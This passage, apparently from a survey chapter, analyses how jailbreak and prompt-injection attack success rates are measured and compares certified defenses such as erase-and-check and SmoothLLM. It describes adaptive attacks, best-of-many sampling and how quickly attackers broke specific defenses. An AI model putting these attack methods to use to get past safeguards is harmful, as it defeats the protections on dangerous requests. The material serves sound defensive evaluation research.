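$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems against which half of all attacks succeed. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. For the first system, it recognizes 90% of successful attacks but also counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

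False positives matter most for strong defenses, because nearly all attacks on them fail. If the true attack success rate is 1%, and a judge recognizes 90% of successes but wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 3.9%. Some judges are much less accurate. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% for the judge in its draft jailbreak benchmark. If these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe responses, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail almost 30% of the time. MLCommons warns against using the results for high-stakes decisions.

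*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judging procedures on eight attacks, using 50 requests and three small open models. The first counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses. The third used a larger language model to score how specific and convincing each answer was.

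| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (repeated revision) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under two of the procedures and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one model and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier scored translation far higher than the language model did and DeepInception far lower, so it isn't simply the stricter of the two. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses, so the table shows that the procedures disagree but not which is most accurate.

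### When can two rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. They compare a violation of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. Adding test prompts wouldn't fix this kind of mismatch in a jailbreak comparison, just as adding patients wouldn't fix it in the trial.

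Their main example is a 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for its attack on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, the token search described earlier. The new attack varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, it generated eight responses under each of 49 settings and submitted the most harmful-looking of the 392 to the judge. GCG got one response per request. Even if each response independently had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the two percentages don't show which attack is better.

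To isolate the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of responses. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. These changes roughly canceled out in the average for a single response, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

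They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, and some of the 83% may be judge error. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that success on a newer Llama model peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it, because the text became incoherent. Still, anyone who reports the best of many attempts for a jailbreak should report the same figure for the plain request.

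Different budgets can reverse a ranking. In the original settings used by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 points on the Vicuna model. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses for each request, while DeepInception drew one. When both could draw at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. (The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

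### From one attempt to fifty

Many published rates describe a single attempt. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%.

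If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.014$ and $K=50$, this is about 51%. The biological rate of 2.9% becomes 77%, and Gemini's 5.7% becomes 95%.

The assumption of equal, independent chances is doing a lot of work here. Suppose 10% of the combinations of request and attack succeed 14% of the time, and the rest never do. The average is still 1.4%, but 50 attempts at each combination would break only about 10% of them. In the extreme case, 1.4% of the combinations always work and the others never do, so repeating them gains nothing. In general, if the attempts on combination $i$ are independent with chance $p_i$,

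$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]\ \le\ 1-(1-\bar p)^K$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. Equal chances give the highest possible result, so 51% is the most that an attacker could expect from blind repetition.

Beyer and colleagues measured how quickly the attack success rate rises as more responses are sampled. They ran GCG for 250 steps on 100 requests, then sampled either one response or 50 from the finished prompt. The last column below shows the success rate that 50 responses would give if every request had the average chance of success.

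| Model | One response | 50 responses | 50, if chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B with "deep alignment" | 4% | 52% | 87% |

Repetition raised every rate substantially, but by less than the formula predicts. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 in the first column and less safe in the second, because more of its requests have a small chance of success. Drawing more responses also takes the attacker little computation. One step of the GCG search used as much computation as 92 responses, and most published attacks use nearly all their computation on the search.

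An attack's success rate can stop rising as the number of attempts grows. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that repeatedly makes random changes to a request's spelling and capitalization. Against one of the paper's defended models, it succeeded on 40.7% of requests within 1,200 attempts, 58.0% within 6,000, and still 58.0% within 7,200. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed on every request, the rate would have reached about 96% by then, so some requests were probably almost immune to this kind of change.

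Success rates also vary between attackers. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If everyone had that chance on each message, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but a minority still produced all the successes. A provider can therefore learn little from a mixed crowd's single-attempt rate about what its most skilled attackers could do.

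More responses also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and a model gives 50 harmless responses to each request, the judge would count at least one success on 39% of requests. When Nguyen and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model each of their 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak, the refusal-phrase method counted a success on every request and the language-model judge on half.

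The 51% is an upper limit only for an attacker who ignores earlier failures when choosing each attempt. An attacker who avoids repeating what has failed could in principle reach 70%, the sum of fifty 1.4% chances. Learning from the failures could raise the total further, because later attempts would have more than a 1.4% chance.

### Attackers who adapt

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack other models over 15 rounds and change its approach after each response. The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds. Across 21 scenarios, the success rate was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% after all 15. Some of this increase may come from repetition alone, since at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed 14% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario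 attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

In a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 defenses, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers propose prompts, score the results and revise the most promising prompts. One used the model's gradients, one trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model improve a pool of earlier attempts. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people.

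Ten of the 12 defenses mainly address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the model reads while working for a user. The table shows results for eight of these against an existing fixed attack and against the adaptive search, which could make up to 800 queries. All but the last row use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
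|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 20 |
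| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The original paper on MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%. StruQ, another trained defense against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key, had been reported to miss almost no attacks. The attacker got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model.

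The other two defenses are for jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text optimized against known attacks to the prompt, and the trained attacker beat it 98% of the time. The same kind of attacker succeeded on 100% of requests against circuit breakers, the training method that had held GCG to 3% in Hu and colleagues' tests. The 3% and 100% figures can both be correct because GCG is a general-purpose search, while the other attacker was trained against this defense. The trained attacker's success rate is much closer to the worst-case failure rate.

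A fixed attack can make even an undefended model look safe. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, and between 47% and 81% of the time with the defenses added. Running only the fixed attack would not have shown whether any of these defenses helped.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and full knowledge of the defense, and they test whether each defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A defense that a trained attacker can break may still stop an opportunist, and they acknowledge that filters have some value for this reason. But the low query counts in the table suggest that many of these defenses wouldn't delay a capable attacker for long. PIGuard, the strongest filter in the table, also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from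 74% to 39%.

The adaptive rates are only lower bounds on the worst case. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, but at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The best person who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so it took a group to succeed in all of them. A developer who had used only the search would have concluded that almost a third of the scenarios were secure.

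Counting each human submission separately would have given a very different impression. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions worked, but competitors still defeated every challenge. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate per submission was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. More likely, the two challenges attracted different people or different amounts of effort, which makes the success rate per submission a poor measure of the defense.

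### Sampling from 100 million jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, reports the most systematic recent test of frontier models. It collects 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. There are 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional framing; 21 additions, such as a false claim of authority; 17 techniques that transform the text or turn it into another medium; and six fixed follow-up messages. They form more than 100 million valid combinations, which the report calls variants.

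This set resembles the grammar of techniques described earlier. To limit cost, Timm and colleagues excluded every method that repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack in response. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The excluded methods include GCG and the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used.

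The harmful goals covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 goals in each domain. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly. Timm and colleagues called a variant universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in one domain.

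Running every combination on every goal was impossible, so they drew 1,000 variants at random and had an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) write another 500 from the same techniques. Both groups then went through three stages:

1. Each variant faced eight goals per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. Those that passed faced 24 new goals in the same domain and had to succeed on at least 12.
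3. The remaining variants faced all 72 goals and had to succeed on at least 54.

The first stage took about 240,000 tests across four models, whereas running every variant on every goal would have taken 2.16 million. The early stages probably removed few universal jailbreaks, because a variant that the judge scores as successful on 75% of a domain's goals would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

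| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Grok, 6.3% of the random variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Both samples came from the same set of techniques, so these large differences come entirely from the choice of combinations. The expert and the random draw were most successful in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding new kinds.

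The comparison between models is convincing because all four were tested on the same variants and goals. It compares whole systems, including the providers' outer filters. Claude Fable 5's provider blocked every plain request in the data before the model produced any text, while GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked most biological and cyber requests but few of the others. All 360 goals are harmful, so the results don't show how often either system would block legitimate work in chemistry or security.

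Judging errors could affect the zero results. Timm and colleagues used three automated evaluators and counted a success only if all three agreed. They checked the combined verdicts against human labels on 600 responses, then had people recheck the disagreements without knowing the earlier verdicts. After this recheck, the false-positive rate was 2.3%, but the combined verdicts missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology.

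The 75% threshold is stricter in practice than it looks. With these error rates, a variant would need to succeed on about 98% of goals for the judge to count 75% on average. Even a variant that worked every time would average 76.4%, and by chance would miss the final threshold about a third of the time. The judge's errors probably aren't spread this evenly, though, and it evidently detected many universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini.

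Timm and colleagues argue that the successes the judge missed don't affect the comparison between models. Their evidence is good for the Grok and Gemini models they checked, where the judge missed 23.0% and 24.7% of successes. They also rechecked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models but found no real successes among them, so the judge's miss rate on successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT is unknown.

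### No successes in 1,000 draws

A test that finds nothing can still give a numerical limit if the testers drew their attacks at random from a defined set. Suppose a share $q$ of all variants is universal against a model. The chance that $n$ independent, uniform draws include none of them is $(1-q)^n$. To get a limit with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for $q$:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

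If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks produce no successes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.3% on the share of attacks that would succeed. If the share were larger, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%.

With 100 million variants, a limit of 0.3% means that the zero for Claude Fable 5 is consistent with up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks built from these 67 techniques. Lowering that limit to 100 jailbreaks in the same way would take about three million draws. The rule can't bring the limit to zero, however many draws find no jailbreak, so it can't replace a certificate.

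Timm and colleagues didn't draw uniformly from all variants, which changes what the 0.3% describes. They spread the 1,000 draws evenly over the 23 core strategies, giving each about 43, and chose the other techniques at random within each strategy. The limit still holds for an average in which every strategy counts equally. (For a given average, spreading the universal jailbreaks unevenly across strategies only makes it less likely that the draws would miss all of them.)

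It may not hold for the share of all 100 million variants, because some strategies may allow many more combinations than others. With 43 draws, the limit for a single strategy is about 6.7%. If one strategy accounted for half of all the variants, and 6.7% of its variants were universal, there would be more than three million universal jailbreaks, and the study would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. Weighting the strategies by how often attackers use them would give another average. Distributionally robust guarantees address this kind of change.

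The rule also assumes that the tests would have detected any universal jailbreak in the sample. If they detected only half, the limit would double to 0.6%. The rule doesn't apply in the same way to the expert's 500 variants, because the expert chose them on purpose. Finding no universal jailbreaks among them is useful evidence that this person's usual combinations don't work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no upper limit on the share of universal jailbreaks in the whole set.

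### What the $14,200 bound covers

Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Their attacker takes variants from the pool in random order and tries each on eight samples. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to about 100 samples in total. The search stops at the first variant that proves universal. The estimated cost is the price of an attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per variant and the number of variants the attacker has to try, adjusted for near-duplicates. For chemical threats, the estimate was $102 for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

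Timm and colleagues had no successes from which to estimate the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they put the rule-of-three limit into the formula, which gave "more than $14,200" in each domain. They report the same figure for biological threats on Grok and Gemini, where they also found no universal jailbreaks. The figure mostly reflects how many variants they sampled. A study that sampled ten times as many and still had no successes could report a bound roughly ten times as high for the same safeguards.

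They describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong because the formula estimates an average cost. If 0.3% of variants are universal, an attacker needs about 333 tries on average but has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. A lucky attacker could therefore spend much less.

Attackers also don't have to draw from this pool at random. On Grok, random selection would need about 16 variants to find a universal jailbreak, while choosing as the expert did would need one or two. An attacker could search against the live model, using methods the study left out, or get a working jailbreak from someone else without searching. An attacker who wants an answer to only one question could use a variant that works on 10% of goals, which the study would have discarded at the first stage.

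*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that the result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety" and that the costs assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. The dollar figures could be wrong in either direction for a real attacker. For example, someone without those tools might have to spend more than the estimate to build an equivalent set of attacks. The ranking is more reliable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the cost formula, the amounts changed considerably, but Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and Claude and GPT still cost much more than either.

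## What can be proved about a jailbreak defense?

Testers can't try every 20-token suffix, but a certificate can cover them all if the set of suffixes has a simple enough structure. The oldest jailbreak certificate covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens with only 21 checks per prompt.

### Deleting tokens until the request reappears

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, the defense that deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time. It labels the prompt harmful if a separate safety filter flags the full text or any shortened version. If an attacker adds 12 tokens to a harmful request and $d$ is 20, the version with 12 tokens deleted is exactly the original request. It makes no difference which 12 tokens the attacker chose. Averaged over a distribution $H$ of harmful requests, this gives

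$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[\mathrm{EC}(P+s)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[\mathrm{filter}(P)\big]\quad\text{for every suffix } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

where $\mathrm{EC}$ (erase-and-check) and $\mathrm{filter}$ equal 1 when they flag a prompt and 0 otherwise. The defense inherits the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate its certified accuracy without running an attack. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all of its 120 test requests.

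Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG, the token search from earlier sections, to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, and 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it. With erase-and-check around the same filter, the proof guarantees that no suffix of that length can hide a request the filter would flag without the suffix.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 50 tokens, including the attacker's, and $d=20$, it is:

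| Where the added tokens may go | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About $1.1\times10^{14}$ |

On one data-center GPU, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

Each check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of error, 21 checks would flag 2% of harmless prompts, and 811 checks would flag 56%. In practice, the errors overlap because the shortened versions are so similar. Both filters still labeled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly in the suffix tests. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster in the tests with inserted blocks, so Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens. DistilBERT's accuracy fell less, probably because they had trained it on shortened harmless prompts.

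The guarantee is only as good as the filter's accuracy on the requests attackers send. DistilBERT's 120 test requests came from the same collection as its training examples, and even for requests like these, the miss rate could be as high as 2.5% by the rule of three. An attacker who rewords a request so that the filter misses it doesn't need a suffix.

### Random changes and a majority vote

Randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification, averages a system's output over many random changes to the input, so that an attacker's small change can't shift the average far. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to jailbreaks by taking a majority vote over the model's responses to $N$ copies of the prompt, each with a share $q$ of its characters replaced at random.

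Robey and colleagues' certificate for SmoothLLM assumes that the attack suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed, and works otherwise. Under this assumption, a counting argument gives the probability that SmoothLLM stops the attack.

Their average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With $q=10\%$, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, and about nine of these fall in the suffix on average. If $k=8$, enough suffix characters change to stop the attack in about 78% of copies. With ten copies, SmoothLLM counts the attack as stopped if at least five copies fail to jailbreak the model, which has a probability of

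$$\sum_{t=5}^{10}\binom{10}{t}\,0.78^{t}\,0.22^{10-t}\approx 0.99$$

The vote raises the chance of stopping the attack from 78% to 99%, but it can also lower that chance. With $q=5\%$, SmoothLLM replaces only eight characters in each copy, and all eight would have to fall in the suffix to disrupt the attack. That happens in fewer than 1% of copies, so the vote would almost never stop the attack.

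In tests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on Llama 2 and Vicuna. It also reduced performance in ordinary use. With $q=5\%$ and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The certificate's weak point is $k$, which depends on the attack and the model and which the defender can't choose or determine from a prompt. The certified set consists of the suffixes that stop working after $k$ character changes, and the only way to find out whether a new suffix belongs is to change its characters and test it on the model. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that still works after $k$ changes.

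Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption by changing more and more characters in attack suffixes. The success rate fell quickly but never reached zero. One of their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 levels off at 4.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that a copy with at least $k$ changes succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the example above, $\varepsilon=5\%$ lowers the chance of stopping the attack from 99% to about 98%.

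How much this more realistic assumption weakens the guarantee depends on how the remaining 5% of successes are spread across suffixes. The curves show average success rates over many prompts. A 5% average could mean that every suffix succeeds on 5% of its changed copies, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 succeeds on every copy, and the vote never stops that suffix. The theorem requires a limit on each suffix's success rate, which can't be derived from the average. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also exclude attackers who adapt to the random changes.

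Later defenses have kept the vote and changed the noise. *Semantic Smoothing*, which Pratap and colleagues audited, rewords the copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first scramble each copy and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. They prove that the defense succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the chance $\alpha$ that the model refuses a single copy satisfies

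$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon}$$

With ten copies and a target of 95%, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.89. This bound follows from the mathematics of voting alone, so it doesn't establish that $\alpha$ is that high for any attack the testers haven't tried. To connect $\alpha$ to the amount of scrambling, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to it, and they call the rate a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, so it can't guarantee a minimum rise, and calling the defense "guaranteed" overstates what has been proved.

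### How many edits can a proof cover?

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify a harmfulness detector without assuming how fragile the attack is. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of a prompt and flags the prompt if the share classified as harmful reaches a threshold $\tau$.

The simplest version hides each token with probability $\beta$. Suppose the detector flags a share $p_A$ of the altered copies of the original request, and an attacker then replaces $d$ of its tokens. An altered copy can come from both the original and the attacked prompt only if it hides all $d$ replaced tokens, which has probability $\beta^d$. Nobody knows how the detector treats the other copies, so the proof allows for the worst case, in which as many as possible of its correct answers were on copies that the attacked prompt can't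 produce. The share it still flags is at least

$$p_{\text{adv}}\ \ge\ p_A-(1-\beta^d)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $p_A=0.995$, two replaced tokens leave at least 0.5% of copies flagged. Three could leave none, so the certificate ends at two.

For other kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues solve a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to reach a required total weight with the lowest possible total value. Each altered copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked one. They add items in order of increasing ratio of value to weight until the total weight reaches $p_A$. The resulting bound is the best possible without knowing more about the detector than $p_A$.

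On 50 AdvBench requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token replacements anywhere in the prompt. With character replacements, as in SmoothLLM, it was 3.84. To approximate suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which they fixed the first ten tokens, added padding at the end, and allowed replacements anywhere after the tenth token. In this test, a Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. The proof covers replacements within the padded text but not insertions or deletions, so it doesn't show that the detector withstands every six-token suffix.

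Even these radii depend on a very low threshold: the system flags a prompt if the detector classifies more than 0.0046% of its altered copies as harmful, or about one in 22,000. Across six representative test configurations, raising the threshold to 10% cut the average certified radius to zero. The certification used a million altered copies per request, and a provider would need tens of thousands per prompt just to tell whether the share classified as harmful exceeded 0.0046%.

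Better mathematics could increase the certified radius of 2.02 on these short requests only slightly. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone could replace an average of 2.12 tokens before a request must lose its harmful meaning. Beyond that point the text may be harmless, in which case a good detector shouldn't flag it. Edit distance is a poor way to define a large set of jailbreaks, because a few edits can remove a request's harmful meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

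An example from the same paper shows that a very large certified set can be useless. As $\beta$ rises to 1 in the suffix test, the system hides everything after the first ten tokens, and the certified radius becomes infinite because a hidden suffix can't change the detector's output. But an attacker could still evade the detector by starting the prompt with ten harmless tokens.

### Between the proof and the best attack

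Certificates give a lower bound on a defense's worst-case robustness, and attacks give an upper bound. To tighten the upper bound, Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that searches against the complete defended system. They tested it with 20-token suffixes and counted a response as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase. On Llama-3-8B, a perplexity filter that had resisted every attack when the search targeted the undefended model resisted none when the search targeted the model and filter together.

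The randomized defenses held up much better under the same attack. Random token replacement resisted it 82% of the time and SmoothLLM 64%. The certificates establish nothing for 20 arbitrary tokens, so the true worst-case figures could be anywhere from zero up to these rates. (The comparison is loose, because the certificates concern a detector's labels and the attack rates concern the model's answers.)

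Chen and colleagues suspect that the true figures are low, since randomness makes attacks harder to find but doesn't remove them. This general point is more convincing than their example, a suffix that tells the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. Such a suffix might get the prompt past a detector, but the attacker would get a refusal.

More recent certificates extend the same approach. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the fixed parts of a prompt intact, randomly remove parts of the user's text, and train the model to handle the gaps. Their certificate again covers only attacks that change a limited number of positions. The method also cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result applies only to the attacks tested.

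Guarantees are harder to prove for conversations than for single messages, partly because a conversation can become unsafe even when a filter approves every message in it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. A certificate for single messages also weakens quickly when multiplied over a conversation. If each turn has a guaranteed 95% probability of being safe, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

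*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on multiplication by grouping similar conversation states. It bounds the chance of staying safe within a group separately from the chance of moving safely to another group. For GPT-4o, this raises the guaranteed chance of staying safe for five turns from 44% to 55%. The guaranteed chance is 32% for GPT-4o over ten turns and falls to 2% for Llama 2 after 20 turns.

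The attacker in this theorem may change at most five characters of a reference message in each turn, which rules out Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn tests of a Crescendo-style attack, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that their analysis may reach beyond small edits. But many attacks would leave a model above a floor of 55%. The floor is also less firm than "certified" implies, because the theorem needs the worst case over every state and every permitted edit, and the experiments estimated its inputs from 100 samples per group, which can easily miss the worst case.

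| Certificate | What the attacker may do | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Add a suffix or one block, up to 30 tokens in tests | The filter's accuracy on plain requests |
| SmoothLLM | Add a suffix that fails after $k$ changes | The value of $k$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Replace about two tokens anywhere | A very low detection threshold |
| Liu and colleagues | Edit five characters in each message | Estimates from sampled conversations |

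Of these, erase-and-check still covers the longest additions, three years after it appeared. The newer work covers other kinds of change, but only when the changes are small.

### Certifying a failure rate

A certificate can also cover a distribution instead of every member of a set. Testers assign probabilities to prompts or conversations, draw a random sample, and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. For example, if 141 of 300 sampled prompts cause failures, the true rate under that distribution is at least 42% with 95% confidence. The method works for role-play, rewording or anything else a program can generate, because it doesn't require reasoning about the set's structure.

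*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies this to conversations. It represents possible questions as points in a network and generates each conversation by moving through the network at random, with probabilities that depend on the current position. A confidence interval bounds the chance that a conversation drawn this way produces a catastrophic response. For the worst model, the certified lower bound was as high as 70%.

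*BEAVER* (2025) makes the choice of prompts the only source of randomness in this kind of test. For each sampled prompt, it calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that the model's output breaks a rule, rather than judging a single response. Using 300 prompts per task, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. At 99% confidence, the lower bounds on the share of risky prompts fell by only one or two percentage points.

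The testers choose the distribution of conversations, and their choice matters much more for showing that a defense is safe than for showing that it is unsafe. A failure rate of at least 70% shows a serious weakness whatever the distribution, because any attacker who can generate the same conversations will succeed about that often, and a better attacker may succeed more often. But an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate would apply only to attackers who choose conversations with the same probabilities as the testers, which adaptive attackers don't do.

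Larger samples don't help with this. In the earlier example with attack families A, B and C, testing a million prompts would give a very narrow interval around either 5.1% or 17.3%, depending on the mix that the testers chose, and neither certificate would be wrong. A provider who reports such a bound therefore needs to publish the distribution with it, preferably in a form that others can sample from. (Wasserstein certificates cover all distributions within a fixed distance of the chosen one.)

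### Proved sets and real jailbreaks

Of the common jailbreaks, role-play comes closest to a set that a proof could cover. If a 20-token request appears word for word in a prompt, with 200 tokens of story before it and 100 after, a filter that checked every continuous passage would eventually reach it, by the same reasoning as in erase-and-check. That would take about 51,000 checks. The filter would also flag any news report or novel that contained such a sentence, and an attacker could evade it by having a character phrase the request differently.

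The certificates described here for sets of attacks don't cover rewording. A past-tense version of a request may differ from the original by only a few tokens, but that can exceed a radius of two, and adding a single word takes it outside a set that allows only replacements. Erase-and-check works by deleting text the attacker added, so it can't restore text the attacker changed. Long conversations are even further outside these sets, because people write each message freely instead of changing at most five characters of a reference message.

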